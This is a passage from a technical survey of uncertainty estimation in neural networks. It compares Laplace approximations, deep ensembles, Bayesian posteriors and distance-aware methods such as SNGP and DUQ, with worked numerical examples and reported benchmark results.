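| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

The improvement on MNIST was large even without noise. On CIFAR-100, the best version still accepted 63% of unfamiliar images as familiar, although the theorem guarantees equal class probabilities infinitely far from the training data.

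Tuning with noise made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. Tuning with small ImageNet photographs, which look more like the training images, improved detection further but made calibration worse still. Each layer has only one adjustable number for its variance, so raising it for unfamiliar images also raises it for familiar images that resemble them.

### Learning the Gaussian during training

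The Laplace approximation does not change the features learned in ordinary training. In *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) instead learn a Gaussian over the last layer's weights together with the rest of the network. Ideally, training would maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the last layer's weights. This takes a lot of computation, so they maximise a lower bound that they can calculate without random sampling.

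*Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training* (2024) describes how to do this in a standard training loop, by updating the Gaussian's parameters alongside the network's weights. An older alternative is to learn the features on small batches, then fit the last layer's distribution to the full dataset.

A prediction needs only one pass through the network. The computation for the last layer grows with the square of its width but is still small compared with that for the whole network. Harrison and colleagues report better accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs than their baselines. The last-layer theorem holds for any Gaussian, however it was obtained, so it also applies here for two-class ReLU networks, though it does not guarantee a low limit on confidence.

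### Language models and larger networks

A language model's last layer has one output for every token in its vocabulary. With 4,096 features and 100,000 tokens, it has about 410 million weights, far too many for a full covariance matrix. Fine-tuning offers a smaller set of weights to average over. In low-rank adaptation, engineers freeze a large weight matrix $W$ and train only a correction to it:

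$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536 weights. A Laplace approximation can treat the trained values of $A$ and $B$ as the mean of a Gaussian, with a covariance based on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. A full covariance matrix would still have 4.3 billion entries for each adapted matrix, so practical versions need a compressed form such as Kronecker factors.

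This Gaussian describes the uncertainty that the fine-tuning examples leave. It treats the pre-trained weights as certain, so it can miss gaps in what the model learned from its original training text. The theorems for ReLU networks also do not cover transformers.

Methods from 2025 and 2026 average over all the weights of large networks without storing a covariance matrix. One approach keeps the weights fixed in every direction that would change the network's outputs on the training data and gives all other directions the same variance. It can sample weights by repeatedly projecting random weight changes onto those other directions.

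In the example with two features, this would fix the first weight and give the second a variance of 1. Confidence would stay at 90% for features (2, 0) and fall to 66% for (2, 5), almost the same as with the Laplace approximation. In a deep network, the permitted changes leave the training outputs only approximately unchanged, and only while the changes are small.

### When unfamiliar inputs have familiar features

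Gillis and Trappenberg point out two limitations of last-layer Laplace approximations. The single Gaussian covers only weights around one trained solution, and restricting it to the last layer ignores uncertainty about the features.

Fixed features are the more serious problem for unfamiliar photographs. Both $m$ and $v$ depend on the input only through $\phi(x)$. If a photograph of an airplane produces the same features as a photograph of a typical cat, the network assigns both the same confidence, whatever covariance the last layer has. In the example with two features, any input that the earlier layers map to (2, 0) gets a confidence of 89.6%. Any reduction in confidence from increasing the prior variance is the same for both photographs.

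Networks sometimes confuse a new class with a familiar one because the two have overlapping features, as Li and colleagues' network did with dogs and cats. Averaging over the weights of its last layer would have left those features unchanged.

A Gaussian over the weights of all the layers could in principle separate two inputs with identical final features, since their logits may respond differently to changes in earlier weights. In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments, including the earlier layers brought little benefit on real photographs. For CIFAR-10 networks tested on house numbers, the AUROC was 94.8% with the Kronecker-factored approximation over all the layers and 96.4% with the last layer alone. Both Gaussians were centred on the same trained network, whose features were trained only to separate the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

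## Ensembles and full Bayesian averaging

Averaging over the last layer's weights leaves the features unchanged. A deep ensemble instead averages the predicted probabilities of several complete networks trained from different random initial weights. Its members can learn different features, so they may disagree about an input that each classifies with near-certainty.

### How disagreement lowers confidence

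All the members fit the same training examples, so they usually give similar answers where the data are dense but may differ elsewhere. Suppose an ensemble has five members and two classes, and each member is 99% sure of its answer. If all five choose class A, the average is still 99%. If three choose A and two choose B, the average probability of A is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.99 + 2 \times 0.01}{5} = 0.598$$

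The total uncertainty of this split prediction is 0.97 bits, of which 0.08 bits come from the members' own uncertainty and 0.89 bits from their disagreement, the epistemic part.

An ensemble's confidence never exceeds the average confidence of its members, because no member gives the ensemble's top class more than its own highest probability. The members' confidence also sets a lower limit. Five members that are each 99% sure can favour at most five classes, so at least one class gets an average probability of 19.8% or more. With ten classes, this ensemble cannot reach the ideal 10% confidence for an input that belongs to none of them.

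### The original experiments

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed ensembles as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods and recommended five members. Each member trains on the full dataset, with its own random starting weights and order of examples. Older ensembles often trained each member on a random sample drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the researchers found that using it made the results worse.

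They also tried adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples with small changes that increase the loss. It helped on handwritten digits, but on house numbers its benefit faded as the ensemble grew.

On ImageNet, they varied only the number of members:

| Members | Error | Cross-entropy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
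| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

On both measures, an ensemble of five members gave almost 90% of the improvement of an ensemble of ten. The compute needed for training and prediction grows in proportion to the number of members, although the members can train in parallel.

On smaller datasets, the researchers compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which Ovadia and colleagues later included in their comparison. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but its predictions can differ only so much because every pass uses the same underlying weights with different units switched off.

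The researchers trained ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout networks on MNIST digits and tested them on letters. As they increased the number of ensemble members or dropout passes, the entropy of the predictions on letters rose much faster for ensembles. Some of the Monte Carlo dropout predictions on letters still had almost zero entropy. The ensemble members' predictions differed least for the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. The results were similar for networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs. On ImageNet, adding members to an ensemble trained only on dogs made its predictions for other objects less confident.

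Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then mixed digits with letters and kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold. Every prediction for a letter is wrong, so a good method should give letters low confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, while ensembles were much more accurate.

### Ensembles far from the data

Each member of a ReLU ensemble still approaches certainty as an input grows. The main theorem of *Know Your Limits* covers both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. It shows that as one feature grows and the others stay fixed, four measures of uncertainty converge to fixed values: the confidence of the averaged prediction, its entropy, the mutual information, and the class variance, which is the variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over the classes.

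Far enough out, each member normally gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the average simply counts the members' votes. With five members and two classes, the limits are:

| Votes | Confidence | Entropy and mutual information | Class variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.16 |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.24 |

Moving the input further from the training data does not change the votes, so the ensemble does not keep growing more uncertain. Because the five members learn from the same data, they are likely to agree more often than independent coin flips, which would all match in one case out of 16. If high blood pressure accompanies one class throughout the training set, all the members will probably learn to associate it with that class, and will then all vote for that class when the value is absurdly high.

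The theorem assumes that in each member's last linear region, the matrix $V$ has no zero entries, so every feature affects every logit. The proof also includes the claim that the measures become insensitive to small changes in any feature, but this requires the classes to have different slopes as well. With logits $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, no entry of $V$ is zero, but the logits always differ by $2x_2$, so the prediction stays sensitive to $x_2$ however large $x_1$ becomes. The measures still approach fixed values as $x_1$ alone grows.

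The researchers illustrated the theorem on two-dimensional points from two interlocking half-moons. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large regions of constant uncertainty extending far beyond the data. These regions were much less apparent for an anchored ensemble, which penalises each member for moving away from its own randomly drawn weights. The penalty keeps the members more diverse, so their decision boundaries spread out more and all members agree on fewer inputs.

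Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, had already found this kind of failure in medical data. They trained models on two sets of intensive-care records, covering 21,139 and 38,072 stays, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record and measured how well the models' uncertainty separated the altered records from the originals.

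As the factor increased, AUROC fell far below 50% for most methods, including ordinary ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. The models were therefore more certain about the corrupted records than about the real ones. Anchored ensembles were among the few exceptions, but they predicted deaths slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.837 on the first collection, compared with 0.847 for ordinary ensembles.

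Methods that detected extreme values mostly failed to detect unfamiliar patients. The researchers excluded groups such as patients with epilepsy or thyroid disorders from training and used them as unfamiliar inputs. Newborns, whose records differed most from the rest, were the only group that any method reliably recognised as unfamiliar.

### Why an exact posterior can be confident everywhere

An ensemble samples only a few settings of the weights. A Bayesian neural network in principle averages over all of them, weighting each by how plausible it is after training:

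$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w), \qquad p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior, chosen before seeing the data $D$, and $p(w \mid D)$ is the posterior. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that even the exact posterior may not be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Researchers often test approximations to the posterior on such inputs as if this uncertainty were guaranteed.

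Suppose a model has only two hypotheses, which start out equally likely. One gives class A a probability of 80% for every input, and the other gives it 20%. After ten training examples from one small region, eight of them in class A, the odds favour the first hypothesis by $4^8/4^2 = 4{,}096$ to 1. The averaged prediction for class A is now almost exactly 80% for every input, so the ten examples have removed nearly all the epistemic uncertainty, even far from the region they came from.

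Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but their posterior still depends on which functions the prior favours. Grefsrud and colleagues show how much a prior can matter with a model that has no inputs and only estimates how common class A is. After $s$ observations of A out of $N$, the estimate is

$$\frac{s + \alpha}{N + 2\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of a prior centred on 50%. After a single observation of class A, the estimate is 100% with $\alpha = 0$, 67% with $\alpha = 1$ and 52% with $\alpha = 10$. With a thousand observations, the choice would hardly matter.

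A neural network's prior also determines how much an observation at one input reveals about others. D'Angelo and Henning study this in infinitely wide networks, which become Gaussian processes under suitable priors, so that exact averaging is possible for regression. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs before training. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between them:

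$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the kernel is proportional to

$$\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert x' \rVert \,\bigl(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\bigr)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. Take a single training point at $(1, 0)$ with a noise variance of 0.01, set $\ell = 1$ and scale both kernels to 1 at that point. The variance of the output after training is then:

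| Test input | Distance from training point | RBF kernel | ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1.41 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| $(5, 0)$ | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

With the ReLU kernel, uncertainty is much lower at the most distant input than at $(0, 1)$, because the distant input lies in the same direction from the origin as the training point. Without biases, a ReLU network's output along a ray from the origin is proportional to distance from the origin, so one observation nearly determines the output along the whole ray.

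D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernels of common architectures gave uncertainties that did not follow the distribution of the training data. They saw behavior consistent with this in finite networks when they sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. Networks built from radial basis functions can help because their kernels are similar to the RBF kernel. But D'Angelo and Henning expect a trade-off, because a prior that lets a network extend a pattern beyond its training data also makes it confident there, even if the pattern does not continue.

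### Weights that keep their prior

A Bayesian network can also become much less accurate under dataset shift. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) discusses a 20-layer ResNet whose posterior had been sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained network. On the most heavily pixelated images, it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

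The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where some pixels near the edge are black (zero) in every image. The weights on these pixels never affect the training loss, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Conventional training with weight decay pulls these weights to zero, but Bayesian averaging draws them at random from that prior.

Suppose 100 such pixels feed into a hidden unit, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. On a normal digit, they contribute nothing. If fog raises all 100 pixels to 0.5, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.5 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$. The conventional network's weights on these pixels are zero, so the fog there does not affect it.

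Averaging over many weight samples does not cancel this noise. If the unit's value before the ReLU would otherwise be zero, the noise makes it positive half the time and negative half the time. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average is 0.2 instead of the zero a linear model would give. Later layers therefore receive values they never received in training.

The problem arises in any direction along which the training inputs do not vary. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data determine the sum of their weights, but the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Noise that makes the pixels unequal then changes the prediction at random. In convolutional networks, the same applies to constant patterns within the small patches that the first layer processes.

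This explains why noise was especially harmful in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, while rotating or shifting digits did less damage. The accuracy of one Bayesian convolutional network trained on MNIST fell to the level of random guessing on foggy and brightened digits, while an ensemble of ten conventional networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On house numbers, the Bayesian networks were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than a single conventional network.

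The last-layer Laplace approximation also lowers confidence through unconstrained weights of this kind, but with two classes it leaves the predicted class unchanged. The effects of random first-layer weights pass through many nonlinear steps, so they can change the predicted class as well. This is harmful when a noisy photograph shows a familiar object, though not when an input belongs to no class.

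Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer's weights that reflects how the training inputs vary:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\alpha$ scales the prior and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the weights have a variance of only $\epsilon$, so they stay close to zero. This prior made Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles in many of the tests, with the largest gains on noisy images and images from other datasets. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network was still less accurate than a conventional one. For convolutional networks on MNIST, the researchers needed another prior, which limits the sum of the weights.

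Deep ensembles avoid this loss of accuracy because weight decay pulls the unused weights, which would otherwise stay at their random starting values, to zero in every member. But weights near zero also prevent the members from disagreeing about whatever appears in those pixels. An unfamiliar symbol at the edge of a digit would therefore affect the ensemble's predictions as little as fog there does.

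Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took hours on eight processors even for small networks, so these experiments do not cover large models. Cheaper approximations can behave very differently from the exact posterior. Several of them, including Monte Carlo dropout, perform well under distribution shift because they remain similar to conventional training.

### Whether one larger network would do as well

Disagreement may be less informative than the five-member example suggests. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated it from the uncertainty of the individual members. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble with members $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and average $\bar{f}$,

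$$U(\bar{f}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert f_m - \bar{f} \rVert^2}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(f_m)}_{\text{members' own uncertainty}}$$

In the 3-to-2 split, the total uncertainty is 0.481, and disagreement accounts for 0.461 of it. If confident members split this way much more often on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, their disagreement would help identify unfamiliar images in a way that no single member's prediction could.

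Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for both groups. The shift had made each member less certain, and disagreement had risen with that uncertainty. The shifted images all belonged to familiar classes, so this result may not hold for new kinds of objects or for inputs far outside the normal range.

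Disagreement also equals the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score. If class A is correct in the 3-to-2 split, the members' average Brier score is 0.784 and the ensemble's is 0.323, a difference of 0.461. The difference would be the same if class B were correct. Abe and colleagues compared this improvement with that from a larger network. An ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets had almost the same average Brier score as a single wider network, and the two tended to improve on the same images. Across many architectures, ensembles and single networks that performed equally well on familiar data also performed about equally well on shifted data.

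Abe and colleagues claim that a suitable single network can match an ensemble, based on comparisons between ensembles and single networks that performed equally well on familiar data. Ovadia and colleagues' finding that doubling the number of filters did not help on heavily shifted CIFAR-10 images seems to conflict with this claim, but extra filters do not guarantee that a single network will perform as well as an ensemble on familiar data. An engineer would still have to find a suitable single network, so training several copies of an existing network is a more predictable way to improve on it.

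In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard for estimating uncertainty. They attribute the strongest results to methods whose members are complete, separately trained networks. Members that share most of their weights, such as Lehmann and colleagues' five linear classifiers on one fixed encoder, have fewer ways to disagree. Fine-tuning whole foundation models lets members differ more, and ensembles of such models had the best calibration under natural shifts in Roschewitz and colleagues' tests. But Gillis and Trappenberg also give top ratings for OOD detection to some methods that measure distance in a single network's feature space, which takes much less computation.

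## Models that measure distance from the training data

An ensemble needs several networks because it detects unfamiliar inputs by how much the networks disagree. A distance-aware model needs only one network, and its uncertainty rises as an input gets further from the training data. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends instead on how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes, so it can be high even if no training example had similar features.

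Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, set out two requirements for a distance-aware network. Its output layer must become more uncertain as an input's features move away from those of the training examples. Its earlier layers, which compute the features $h(x)$, must also preserve meaningful distances between inputs:

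$$L_1 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \leq \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \leq L_2 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert, \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2$$

With $L_1 = 0.5$ and $L_2 = 2$, two inputs that are 10 units apart must have features between 5 and 20 units apart. The lower bound stops different inputs from sharing the same features, and the upper bound stops tiny changes, such as noise, from moving the features far.

Liu and colleagues also give a worst-case argument for equal probabilities on unfamiliar inputs. If a network gives two classes 90% and 10% and the second class is correct, the Brier score, summed over the classes, is 1.62 (lower is better). Equal probabilities score 0.5 whichever class is correct. The argument is deliberately pessimistic, because an unfamiliar input may be closely related to a known class, as a pickup truck is to a truck.

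Their formal definition of distance awareness fits the idea less well, because it uses the average squared distance from an input to all training inputs. If half of the training inputs are at $-5$ and half at 5, this average is 50 at either group but only 25 at zero, where there are no data. The output layer they propose avoids this problem because it responds mainly to nearby training examples.

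### Feature collapse

Networks trained only to separate classes can easily violate the lower bound. Suppose class A has $x_1$ near $-1$, class B has $x_1$ near 1, and $x_2$ varies between $-1$ and 1 in both. Only $x_1$ separates the classes, so the network may learn the single feature $h(x) = x_1$. The input $(1, 10)$ then has the same feature as $(1, 0)$, a typical member of class B 10 units away, so no output layer can tell them apart. If the features were $(x_1, 0.5x_2)$, the two inputs would be 5 units apart in feature space, and a distance-aware output layer could respond to that distance.

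This loss of distinctions is called feature collapse. Liu and colleagues illustrated it with points from two interlocking half-moons. When they made only the output layer distance-aware, uncertainty still depended strongly on distance from the class boundary. When they also constrained the earlier layers, uncertainty rose with distance from the data in nearly every direction, much as it did for a Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs.

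### Constraining the earlier layers

Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), uses residual networks, whose blocks add a correction to their input, $h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)$. If $g_l$ multiplies distances by at most $\alpha < 1$, the correction can shorten or lengthen the distance between two inputs by at most that fraction:

$$(1 - \alpha)\lVert x - x' \rVert \leq \lVert h_l(x) - h_l(x') \rVert \leq (1 + \alpha)\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

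These factors multiply from block to block. After 12 blocks with $\alpha = 0.1$, the overall factor lies between 0.28 and 3.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it lies between 0.0002 and 130, so distances can collapse almost completely.

A layer that multiplies its input by $W$, adds constants and applies ReLU can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most the largest singular value of $W$, known as its spectral norm. At each training step, SNGP estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a limit $c$, scales $W$ down so that the norm equals $c$. If the norm is 3 and $c$ is 0.9, SNGP multiplies every weight by 0.3.

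Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that real networks cannot preserve distances strictly. A network's features usually have fewer dimensions than its inputs, so it loses some information. A very low limit $c$ also pushes each block towards passing its input on unchanged, which makes the network less able to learn. The researchers therefore choose $c$ using validation data and accept approximate preservation.

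### A Gaussian process as the output layer

SNGP replaces the usual last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The similarity between two inputs depends on the distance between their features:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert^2\right)$$

An exact Gaussian process would have to invert a matrix with a row for every training example. SNGP avoids this with random Fourier features:

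$$\Phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh(x) + b)$$

The entries of $W$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and both stay fixed during training. The experiments used $D = 1{,}024$. The inner product $\Phi(x)^\top \Phi(x')$ approximates $k(x, x')$ because averaging $2\cos(A)\cos(B)$ over the random shifts gives $\cos(A - B)$, and averaging that over the random weights gives the exponential above.

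Training adjusts the earlier layers and a weight vector $\beta_k$ for each class $k$, whose logit is $\Phi(x)^\top \beta_k$. In the last epoch, SNGP also fits a last-layer Laplace approximation to these weights, with $\Phi(x)$ as the features and a separate covariance matrix for each class. The logits then follow a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each class. To make a prediction, SNGP averages the softmax over this Gaussian, either by sampling logits or by using the softened logit. Both methods run the earlier layers only once per input.

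The Laplace approximation for an ordinary ReLU network has to offset a mean logit that keeps growing with distance. In SNGP, the cosines keep the logits bounded, and the mean logit shrinks towards zero as the features move away from the training examples. Suppose there are two classes and one training example, where the mean logit is 4 and the variance is 0.1. With an exact Gaussian process, the prediction changes with feature distance as follows:

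| Feature distance | Mean logit | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 98.1% |
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.67 | 89.7% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 61.3% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 50.9% |

Most of the drop in confidence comes from the shrinking mean. At a distance of 2, confidence would be 63.2% even with no variance. The model returns to nearly equal probabilities, like the radial basis function networks that Hein and colleagues analysed, but it measures distance between features instead of inputs.

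### Results for SNGP

The 2022 tests compared SNGP with an ordinary network, a network with only the new output layer, and an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. They used a Wide ResNet for the CIFAR datasets, a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet, and the language model BERT for requests to a chatbot. They also included the bacteria task that Ovadia and colleagues had used.

| Test | Ordinary | Output layer only | SNGP | Ensemble |
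|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10: ECE | 15.3% | 10.0% | 9.9% | 9.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100: ECE | 25.8% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 14.6% |
| Corrupted ImageNet: ECE | 10.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10 or house numbers: AUROC | 94.6% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10: AUROC | 79.5% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| Chatbot requests: AUROC | 89.7% | 94.1% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Bacteria: AUROC | 64.0% | 65.4% | 67.2% | 67.1% |

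SNGP was about as accurate as the ordinary network on clean images, scoring 95.7% against 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% against 76.2% on ImageNet. It greatly improved calibration on corrupted images, but it hardly helped a network trained on CIFAR-100 identify CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar.

In the 2022 results, nearly all the improvement on images came from the output layer. Constraining the earlier layers made a clear difference only for the chatbot and, to a lesser extent, the bacteria. The 2020 results had suggested that constraining those layers also mattered for images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the new output layer alone had an ECE of 17.5%, compared with 9.0% for full SNGP. One possible reason for the difference is that the 2022 version also fits the overall size of the variance on held-out data, which works much like temperature scaling.

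Spectral normalisation limits how much a network changes the distances between raw inputs, but those distances may be a poor measure of differences in meaning. Two photographs of cats can differ in more pixels than photographs of a cat and a dog in similar poses, and adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. Liu and colleagues found that data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, also improved results with the new output layer. The network can learn from these copies which changes matter, but only for the kinds of change that engineers include.

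SNGP is much faster than an ensemble. In the 2020 tests, it took 6.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary network and 38.1 for the ensemble. The two approaches also work well together. An ensemble of ten SNGP models reduced ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images to 4.2%.

### Class centroids and inducing points

Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, proposed deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which compares an input with one central point, or centroid, per class. For class $c$, with centroid $e_c$ and a learned matrix $W_c$, the network computes

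$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the centroid and $\sigma$ sets the scale. The predicted class is the one with the largest $K_c$. Unlike softmax probabilities, these values don't have to sum to 1, so they can all be close to zero when an input resembles none of the classes. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an average squared difference of 0.01 per dimension gives $K_c = 0.61$, while a difference of 0.09 gives 0.01.

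Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and gradually moves each centroid towards the average features of its class. To discourage feature collapse, DUQ adds a penalty that keeps the gradient of $\sum_c K_c$ with respect to the input close to length 1. This penalty is weaker than the lower bound on distances, because a gradient can have length 1 and still point entirely along $x_1$, in which case small changes in $x_2$ have almost no effect on the network's output.

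In the 2020 comparison by Liu and colleagues, DUQ was 94.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for an ordinary network. Its ECE on corrupted images was also worse, at 18.3% compared with 15.3%. DUQ was much better than the ordinary network at distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Its area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of separation, was 0.973, compared with 0.781 for the ordinary network and 0.990 for SNGP.

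DUQ is hard to train with many classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training DUQ with the gradient penalty failed to produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalisation and choosing the settings carefully made training possible.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) introduced a successor called DUE. It combines spectral normalisation with deep kernel learning, which trains a Gaussian process together with the features it uses. A small set of learned reference points, called inducing points, represents the full training set. The paper reports that DUE, trained on CIFAR-10, was better than any other single-pass method at detecting images of house numbers as unlike its training data. But in a one-dimensional test by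 Liu and colleagues, the predictions of a Gaussian process with inducing points depended on where those points lay and didn't always return to zero far from the data.

### Evidence from a density over features

A *Natural Posterior Network* (2021) treats the training data near an input as a number of observations, called evidence, and combines them with a prior. If the prior gives all $K$ classes equal probability and counts as $n_0$ observations, the prediction is

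$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{n_0/K + n(x)\,p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x)}{n_0 + n(x)}, \qquad n(x) = N\,q(h(x))$$

Here $q$ is the estimated density of the training features, and $N$ is a constant that sets the total amount of evidence. The density comes from a normalising flow, an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution to fit the data. With ten classes, $n_0 = 10$ and a network output of 95%, confidence falls from 86.5% with evidence of 90 to 17.7% with evidence of 1 and 10% with none.

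For a ReLU network, two conditions are enough to make the evidence approach zero, and every class's probability approach $1/K$, as an input $x$ is scaled up by a factor $a$. In a ray's last linear region, the features are $h(ax) = aVx + c$, where $V$ and $c$ now describe the features instead of the logits. The first condition is that $Vx$ is not zero, so the features grow without bound as $a$ increases. The second is that the density falls to zero at infinity, which is true of any density with a bounded slope because it must integrate to 1.

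If every hidden unit switches off, as in the small network along the direction $(3, -2)$, the features stop changing, and so does the evidence. The guarantee also covers only distance in scale, so feature collapse can still give an unfamiliar photograph as much evidence as a familiar one.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Detecting unusual inputs is different from predicting errors. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether single-network methods can predict errors under dataset shift. It used corrupted CIFAR images, corrupted street scenes, and simulated drives with increasing rain or a lower sun. In the street scenes and simulated drives, the networks classified every pixel.

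The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions. The researchers call this calibration, but it measures only how well the uncertainty ranks incorrect predictions above correct ones, since most of these methods don't give their uncertainty as a probability. DDU, the feature-density method, fits a Gaussian to each class's features in a spectrally normalised network.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street scenes | Simulated drives |
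|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 78.2% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6% | 81.8% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| DUQ | 77.3% | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed |
| Feature density (DDU) | 67.3% | 63.5% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-network method that consistently beat softmax entropy, though it was slightly worse on the simulated drives. They argue that feature density does badly because it doesn't depend on the network's prediction. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may be easy to misclassify even though its features are common, and an unusually bright 1 may have rare features but be easy to recognise.

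The researchers also varied the strength of the constraints on networks trained on MNIST. Stronger constraints did not reliably improve the ranking for SNGP, DUQ or DDU. For DUQ, a stronger penalty tended to make the ranking worse (correlation $-0.83$). They suspect that pixel distances are not meaningful for images.

Parts of the criticism are too broad. Liu and colleagues' 2020 paper reports ECE on corrupted images, although Postels and colleagues write that it tested SNGP's calibration only on familiar data. Postels and colleagues' test also uses DDU for only part of its intended purpose. DDU uses feature density for epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty, according to the software library *probly* (2026), so density alone was never meant to identify ambiguous inputs.

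Liu and colleagues (2022) similarly recommend using distance from the class boundary to find ambiguous inputs when the test data resemble the training data, and distance from the training data to guard against unfamiliar inputs. SNGP's prediction uses both distances, which may explain why it ranked errors better than feature density did.

### Use with pretrained models

Recent work has applied distance-aware output layers to features from large pretrained models. *PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) extends the Natural Posterior Network to predict how switching genes on or off changes a cell's gene activity. It starts from gene representations learned by scGPT, a model pretrained on data from individual cells. When a gene is unlike those in the training data, evidence falls and the prediction moves towards the activity of an untreated cell. The low evidence distinguishes this fallback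 from a confident prediction that the change will have no effect. Cheng and colleagues report that filtering out unreliable predictions improved accuracy by more than 3% over comparable methods.

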